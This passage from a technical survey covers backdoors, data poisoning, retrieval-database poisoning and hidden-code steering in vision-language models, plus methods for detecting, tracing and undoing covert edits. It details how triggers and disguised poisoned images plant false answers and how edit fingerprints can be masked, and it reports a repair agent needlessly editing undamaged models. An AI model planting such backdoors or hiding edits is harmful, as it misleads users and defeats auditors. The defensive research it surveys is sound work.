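The broadest comparison is *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark from November 2025. It tests twelve attack methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters. Three methods use a text trigger, five use an image trigger and four use both. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned roughly 200 of about 20,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 1%.

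They sort what a backdoor can make the model do into five categories:

- targeted refusal, where the model declines to answer
- malicious injection, where it answers normally and then adds the attacker's text
- jailbreak, where it follows harmful instructions
- concept substitution, where it replaces one concept with another
- perceptual hijack, where it responds as if it had been shown a picture chosen by the attacker

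Concept substitution is closest to a false answer about a pictured object. For four of the categories, the table gives the range of success rates, in percent, across both models and all the methods tested.

| Behavior | Text trigger | Image trigger | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100 | 0–100 | 100 |
| Malicious injection | 100 | 0–94 | 99–100 |
| Concept substitution | 18–78 | 0–70 | 27–78 |
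| Perceptual hijack | 98–100 | 1–99 | 96–99 |

Text triggers worked almost every time except in concept substitution, where no method succeeded more than 78% of the time. The researchers suggest that such fine-grained changes of meaning are harder to plant, at least through the visual encoder. A model can learn to give the same refusal whenever the trigger appears, but to swap one object for another it has to change only the relevant part of its answer.

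Some of the concept substitutions barely depended on the trigger. With a small patch as the image trigger, LLaVA named the attacker's concept in 17% of the pictures that had the patch and 11% of those that didn't. This is hardly a backdoor, since ordinary users would get the false answers without the patch.

Image triggers varied much more. The two methods that change a large part of the picture worked well on LLaVA, while the small patch and a faint wave pattern mostly failed. But when the share of poisoned data rose from 1% to 5%, the patch's success on LLaVA rose from 0% to 99% for targeted refusal and from 17% to 65% for concept substitution. So the table shows that models learn text triggers from fewer examples, but it doesn't rule out that they can learn small image triggers. The direct weight changes in *TrojanMaxxing* also worked with faint image triggers, though for different tasks.

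When a backdoor had both a text trigger and an image trigger, the models mostly relied on the text. For targeted refusal, the text trigger alone worked about as often as both together, while the image trigger alone did nothing. An attacker would presumably require both triggers to make accidental activation less likely, but the text alone is enough to set off this backdoor. The image trigger did contribute in concept substitution. One method on LLaVA succeeded 48% of the time with the text trigger alone, 8% with the image trigger alone and 63% with both.

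The attacked models scored slightly lower on ordinary questions about pictures, down from 76.7 to about 75 for LLaVA and from 83.1 to about 82 for Qwen. The drop most likely comes from the extra training rather than the backdoors, because attacks that failed completely lowered the scores by the same amount. The researchers compared each attacked model with the original, not with a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so the comparison includes any effect of fine-tuning itself. A tester who treated such a drop as a sign of a backdoor would also flag many harmless fine-tuned models.

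Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, found that a specially altered image can activate a backdoor planted through text, without any further change to the model. So a defender who finds a text backdoor can't rule out an image trigger.

### Poisoned pictures that look normal

Data poisoning, like an edit without a trigger, can change a model's answers to ordinary photos. Xu, Yao and colleagues say in *Shadowcast* (2024) that they were the first to do this to vision-language models. A poisoned model mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden in one test, and a car's "check engine" light for the low-fuel light in another. The researchers also made models describe junk food as healthy, in fluent text that could persuade a reader.

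The poisoned examples look normal because their captions are true. To target the basilica, an attacker would start with photos correctly captioned as the Almudena Cathedral in Madrid. The attacker would then alter each photo, too slightly for people to notice, until the visual encoder turned it into nearly the same vectors as a photo of the Sagrada Família. A person checking the data would see a cathedral with a matching caption. But the model would learn to associate the vectors for the Sagrada Família with text about the Almudena, and later apply that text to real photos of the basilica.

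The poisoned pictures in *Shadowcast* are made in much the same way as adversarial images, but they go to the developer instead of the user. An adversarial image makes the model give a wrong answer about the altered image itself. The *Shadowcast* pictures change what the model learns during training, so users later get the false answer with unaltered photos.

Xu and colleagues give this as their main reason for taking poisoning seriously. They say attacks made while a vision-language model is in use have little effect on everyday users, because someone has to prepare a malicious input each time. That is mostly fair, though an altered photo in a popular online encyclopedia could mislead everyone who copied it from there.

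They report that as few as 50 poisoned examples were enough. Their clean training set had 3,500 pairs, so 50 adds about 1.4%, similar to the share in *BackdoorVLM*. This doesn't show whether 50 would be enough in a set of millions. The attack also worked after image compression, and when the attacker prepared the images with a different model from the one the developer trained. In the main setup, the developer trained the language model and left the visual encoder frozen. That presumably helped the attacker, because the vectors the attacker had imitated stayed the same.

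In *BackdoorVLM*'s tests, *Shadowcast* succeeded 0% of the time on both models. *BackdoorVLM* explains that *Shadowcast* was designed to swap similar concepts, whereas these tests swapped concepts from different categories. *Shadowcast* had swapped one politician for another and one warning light for another, which fits that explanation, and swapping a cathedral for a basilica would be similar. *BackdoorVLM* also lists *Shadowcast* as a backdoor with an image trigger, but users' photos need to contain only the subject. Honest users would include the subject anyway, which makes *Shadowcast* poisoning without a backdoor.

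A model poisoned this way would misidentify what the photo shows, much like a model whose recognition someone had edited. If asked in text alone where the Sagrada Família is, it would probably still answer "Barcelona", because the captions never mention the basilica. An editor can test the altered model and fix that contradiction before publishing, but a poisoner can't easily do so because they have to wait for somebody else to train the model.

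### Poisoned databases and hidden code

An attacker can also produce the same false answer by planting false entries in a database the model searches, without changing its weights or poisoning its training data. Many systems look up relevant pictures and text in such a database before they answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked these systems by adding one false picture-and-caption pair to the database for each question. In their example, a picture of a red Eiffel Tower leads the model to answer "red" when someone asks what color the tower is. On one set of questions, the systems gave the attacker's answer up to 46% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the systems' components, and up to 57% when the attacker could adapt the picture to the search component.

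That set had only 125 questions and a database of 229 entries, so there were few other entries the model could have retrieved instead of the false ones. On a larger set, the rate was 15–23%, probably because the model received two entries per question and at most one was the planted pair. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attacker with even less control, who adds one altered picture per question and no text. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so an auditor who inspected them would find nothing. But once someone finds the false entry, deleting it removes the false answer. Each entry also targets a particular question, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

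The other route is the program that runs the model. People who download a model often get code describing how its layers fit together, as well as the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added a small piece of code that checks the text for a trigger. If the trigger is there, the code adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals, which pushes the answer toward what the attacker wants. Otherwise it adds zero.

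The model therefore answers inputs without the trigger exactly as before, which no edit to shared weights can guarantee. Comparing the learned weights with the originals wouldn't reveal the backdoor, although the attacker still has to store the added vector somewhere in the files. Briglia and colleagues conclude that auditors should also inspect the code that comes with a model. A careful reader might find the check for the trigger there, whereas an edited weight matrix contains no such readable instruction.

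## Can a covert edit be detected, traced or undone?

What a defender can learn about a covert edit depends mostly on whether they have the original model, only the altered copy, or only its answers. Researchers have used text-only models to test nearly all the methods for finding and undoing edits.

### The original file or a signed checksum

A checksum is a short string computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one weight produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum. A developer can publish a model's checksum and sign it with a private digital key so that an attacker can't substitute a different one. Anyone who downloads the model can then recompute the checksum and compare it with the published one. This check works the same way for text and multimodal models, and the user doesn't need a copy of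 the original.

A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the developer released, but not that its contents are true. A company that edited a falsehood into its own product would sign the edited file. The makers of PoisonGPT could also have published a correct, signed checksum for their upload, and a user would have had to notice that the signature wasn't EleutherAI's.

A checksum mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because legitimate changes also cause one. Developers correct mistakes, hospitals fine-tune models on medical questions, and hobbyists store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The checksum doesn't show whether one number changed or all of them, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. The checksum also has to cover every file that comes with the model, including the code, where Briglia and colleagues put their backdoor.

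A defender who has the original model can undo any edit by going back to it, but loses any useful training in the altered copy.

### Reading an edit from the difference

An auditor who has the model's weights from before and after an edit can often find out what the edit was about. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) present this as a privacy attack in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. In their scenario, a developer edits a model to remove private information, such as someone's phone number, and an attacker compares the two versions to find out what the developer removed. An auditor could use the same calculation to look for a planted falsehood. In their impact statement, they suggest that regulators could use it to check that an update contains only the stated corrections.

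The first stage finds the subject of the edit. ROME adds a rank-one matrix $\Delta W$ to the weights, and multiplying it by the matrix $C$ from ROME's formula gives

$$\Delta W\,C=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

After a single edit, every row of the difference is a multiple of the key $k_*$, the vector that identifies the subject. The auditor runs a list of names through the original model and looks for the one whose key points in the same direction. This works because the key depends mostly on the name and very little on the rest of the question. After a batch of edits, the rank of the difference normally equals the number of edits, and the auditor looks for the names whose keys fit best into the space those edits span.

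The second stage finds the question. The auditor tries a list of question templates with the recovered name on both models and measures the entropy $H$, or how uncertain each model is about the next token. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

If the entropy for "The Sagrada Família is in the city of" falls from 2 to 0.1, the template scores 19. A fall from 2 to 1.5 would score 0.33.

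Sun and colleagues recovered 93–100% of the edited subjects from batches of 10 to 100 edits, made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For MEMIT edits to Llama 3 from Meng and colleagues' dataset, the right template ranked first about half the time and in the top 20 at least 94% of the time. The top-20 rate was 76–90% for a dataset of ordinary questions. A shortlist of 20 is good enough for an auditor, who can ask the original and edited models all 20 questions.

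They also compared only the outputs of the two models, which would suit an outsider with access to a hosted model before and after an update. For the same MEMIT edits to Llama 3, this method found 96% of the subjects in batches of 10, but 68% in batches of 100.

The main limitation is that the lists of names and templates must include the right ones. That is a reasonable expectation for famous buildings but much less so for obscure chemistry. The auditor must also know which editing method was used, and the main tests cover only differences made up entirely of edits. If the publisher had also fine-tuned the model, the difference would include the effects of that training.

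Sun and colleagues also offer developers a way to disguise the fingerprint, to protect the people whose data they remove. An attacker could misuse this method to hide a falsehood, but it doesn't hide that the weights changed, and its strongest settings damage the model.

The number of edits could be as useful to an auditor as their content. Suppose a publisher lists three corrections, but the difference between the two versions has rank four. If the update consists only of edits like these, one of them is missing from the list. (In practice, rounding adds a little noise to the difference, so the auditor would count only its strong components.)

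### Only the edited weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to infer the answer an edit had planted, using only the altered weights. For their method, EditScope, they made hundreds of edits with known answers and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. They then trained one layer of the model until it produced the planted answer for each matrix. They always gave the model the same five meaningless tokens, so the answer could only come from the matrix.

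After training on 600 edits, EditScope correctly identified the planted answer in 88.5–99.7% of new edits made with ROME or r-ROME on four text models. The rate was at least 85% for kinds of fact that weren't in the training set. It exceeded 99% for MEND and was 91% for MEMIT on Qwen2.5, but only 66% on Mistral. For AlphaEdit it was below 3%. Youssef and colleagues think that EditScope works because most editing methods make the model far too confident in the new answer, and that AlphaEdit avoids this.

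If an attacker had edited a model to say that the Sagrada Família is in Madrid, EditScope would ideally output "Madrid". The auditor would still have to find out what the model now places there. A separate classifier predicts the type of fact that was edited, such as a location or a profession. On Llama 3, it was right 92% of the time when choosing between two types, but only 27% of the time when choosing among 30.

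Youssef and colleagues say they need neither the original weights nor any part of the edited fact, which is true when EditScope is applied to a suspect matrix, but its training examples were made by editing the clean model. A defender who could make those examples could also subtract the clean matrix from the suspect one and use the more direct method. EditScope also gives an answer for any matrix, so the output "Madrid" isn't evidence that somebody edited the model.

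### Removing the edit without the original

The same paper describes a way to undo edits that needs no training. It uses singular value decomposition to separate a matrix's strong channels from its weak ones. Take a tiny matrix and an edit that adds 9 to its last entry:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

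Each number on the diagonal is the strength of one channel. The edit has made the third channel by far the strongest, so a defender who has never seen $W$ might guess that it contains the edit and remove it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit is gone and the other two channels are intact, but the third entry is now 0 instead of the original 1. If the edit had added only 1.5, the third channel would have had a strength of 2.5. Removing the strongest channel would then have deleted the unedited channel of strength 3 and left the edit in place. The method therefore depends on the edit being strong compared with everything else in the matrix.

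In GPT2-XL, the strongest channel after a ROME edit pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several strong channels. The next table shows how often, in percent, removing channels restored the original answer after ROME edits. In the best setting for each model, the researchers removed 11 to 15 channels.

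| Model | Original answer back, one channel removed | Original answer back, best setting | Planted answer still there, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

The method is better at removing the planted answer than at restoring the original. For example, one edit changed Llama 3's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and the repair then changed it to the United States. A defender who removes a falsehood this way may unknowingly replace it with another.

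Removing 15 channels didn't seem to hurt Llama 3 otherwise, since it scored about as well as the edited model on six standard tests. AlphaEdit's changes stand out less, so the defender has to remove far more channels. The best result for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 was 64%, after removing 2,162 of at most 4,096 channels in each edited matrix. The six tests used ROME edits, so they don't show how such a large removal affects the rest of the model.

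Removing channels can also help detect an edit. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 passages of ordinary text with 0 to 15 channels removed, and counted the different continuations for each passage. Unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 on average, compared with 2.46 after a ROME edit. For Llama 3 the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. An auditor could run this test without having the original weights or knowing what the edit was about. However, these averages don't show how many unedited models the test would wrongly flag.

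Mao and colleagues write in their 2026 benchmark paper that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. That seems too pessimistic for ROME, where removing a few channels usually undid the edit, but it describes AlphaEdit more accurately.

### A list of suspect facts

The first attempts to detect edits aimed to identify which facts on a given list had been changed. An earlier paper from Youssef's group, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), introduced the task. The researchers edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, then asked the models reworded questions about edited and unedited facts. For each answer, they recorded the internal signals in the last layer and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a simple classifier on these records to label each fact as edited or unedited.

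The clearest sign of an edit was an unusually high probability for the new answer, which appeared after ROME edits. ROME also left the internal signals for edited and unedited facts well separated. The learned editors MEND and MALMEN left subtler traces in these signals.

A defender usually doesn't know any of the attacker's edits, so they have no labelled examples from the suspect model. The paper instead edits a related model built on the same base and trains the classifier on those edits. It reports that the classifier kept its performance when applied to another model.

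Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT2-XL. Their classifier detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and it could detect in-context edits from output probabilities alone, but it did poorly on editing methods it hadn't been trained on. This result is compatible with the earlier paper's, which varied the model rather than the editing method. A defender often knows which base model a suspect copy came from but rarely knows how an attacker edited it.

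Another limitation is that the classifier needs a list of possible targets, a requirement that Youssef and colleagues call highly impractical in their 2025 paper. This matters less for subjects like landmarks, where a defender can list the likely targets, but there it may be easier to compare the model's answers with a reliable source. A classifier is most useful when no such source exists, and even then it shows only that somebody edited a fact, not that the new version is false.

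### Edits in the prompt

An in-context edit doesn't change the model's weights, so checking the weights can't reveal it. An app's operator can read the full prompt and delete the added text, but a user usually sees only their own question and the answer.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tested whether the ten highest next-token probabilities are enough to detect such an edit. Some companies return these probabilities with each answer. On GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier reached F1 scores of 83–86%. (F1 combines the share of edits it caught with the share of its alarms that were right.)

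Those scores come from a test in which half the prompts contained an edit. On Llama 3.1, the classifier caught 86% of the edited prompts, and the published precision implies that it also flagged about 21% of the unedited ones. If only one prompt in 100 were edited, 10,000 prompts would produce about 86 correct alarms and 2,100 false ones, so about 4% of the alarms would be correct.

The comparison may also have made the task too easy. The edited prompts contained a false statement and worked demonstrations, while the unedited ones contained only the question. The classifier may have learned only to recognise that something came before the question. It could therefore also flag prompts to which an app has added an accurate news article.

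To undo these edits, Youssef and colleagues place a special "reversal token" just before the user's question. They leave the model unchanged and train only the vector for this token, using the loss

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(P_r\,\|\,P_o)+\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,P_o)$$

where $P_o$ is the model's output for the question alone, $P_r$ its output for the edit, the token and the question together, and $P_n$ its output for just the token and the question. The first term trains the token to cancel the edit. The second stops it from changing answers when there is no edit.

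In the paper, such tokens recovered the original answer more than 80% of the time on several models, but only 45% to 78% of the time on GPT2-XL. The best tokens don't correspond to any real word, so only someone with access to the model's internals can add them. The researchers also looked for ordinary tokens that a user could type. Mao and colleagues later found reversal less dependable. It recovered only some answers, worked better on larger models, and varied with how they prompted the model.

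A token that makes a model ignore earlier text could also make it ignore useful information. If an app had added the news that Messi had joined Inter Miami, the model might go back to naming Paris Saint-Germain as his club. The reversal restores the answer the model would have given on its own, which helps only if that answer was right.

### Traces in multimodal weights

Searches found no detector of knowledge edits that had been tested on a multimodal model. The closest work, *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026), planted faults, though not false facts, in two small models, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, and had a coding agent (GPT-6 Astra) try to repair them. In the main test, the faults rescaled a quarter of the rows in a connector matrix, added noise to a few weights in the visual encoder and reversed the signs of some rows in the language model.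 The damaged models were worse at questions such as whether a circle was left of a square. The agent received the damaged weights, a few labelled examples and a limited number of test scores, but not the original weights.

The agent repaired both models thanks to a side effect of how their weights were stored. The original weights had 16-bit precision, but the files stored them as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of each were zeros. Computing the faults in 32-bit arithmetic made some of those bits nonzero in most of the damaged weights. Similarly, if every number in a table has two decimal places except for one row with entries like 0.518, somebody has probably changed that row.

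Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. The models gave the same answers to every test question as before, so the faults were still there, but the agent could no longer repair them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | SmolVLM | LFM2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Damaged, not rounded | 38.5 | 55.5 |
| After the agent's repair | 83.9 | 72.5 |
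| Damaged and rounded | 38.5 | 53.8 |
| After the agent's repair | 38.8 | 57.5 |

(The two damaged figures for LFM2-VL differ because the averages cover different sets of runs.)

An edit to a multimodal model could leave the same trace of extra bits if the editor worked in 32-bit arithmetic and published the result in that format. An auditor could check any part of the model for it with very little computation and without the original weights. But people routinely store models in 16 bits, which would remove the trace, so the absence of extra bits is only weak evidence that a model is unedited.

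Rescaling a row of weights can leave a detectable pattern even after rounding. If you multiply the whole numbers by 1.4 and round the results, you never get 2, 5 or 9, and a rescaled and rounded row of weights has similar gaps. In six damaged copies of SmolVLM, a test for these gaps ranked a rescaled row above a healthy one at least 99% of the time. The agent used such evidence on SmolVLM only after a sentence in its prompt suggested looking for that kind of pattern. With this hint, its repairs raised accuracy by 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 with a placebo hint. But when given six undamaged copies and the same hint, the agent edited all six, so a defender who used it on clean models could harm them.

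This test would probably miss a knowledge edit. It works only if someone has multiplied a whole row by the same number, and Aluguvelly found that it did no better than chance on a same-sized rank-one update (the kind ROME makes).

Aluguvelly also tried repairing the rounded models by ordinary training. Training the whole connector matrix raised SmolVLM's accuracy by 36.5 points, more than the hinted agent did, but it changed nearly every weight in the matrix and restored at most one damaged weight to its original value. If a defender used such training to correct a planted falsehood, the model might answer the training questions correctly but still give the false answer to other questions.

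The methods for text models might work on the language model inside a multimodal one, since the algebra is the same, but they would need new tests for edits made with pictures. Sun and colleagues rely on a name producing nearly the same key in every question. Two photos of the Sagrada Família can produce quite different signals, so a list of candidate photos would probably give weaker matches. Both their method and the removal of channels look for changes concentrated in a few channels, and fine-tuning the whole connector to plant a falsehood may not leave such a pattern. An auditor without the original weights would then have to rely on the model's answers, for example by asking where the basilica is both in text and with a photo.
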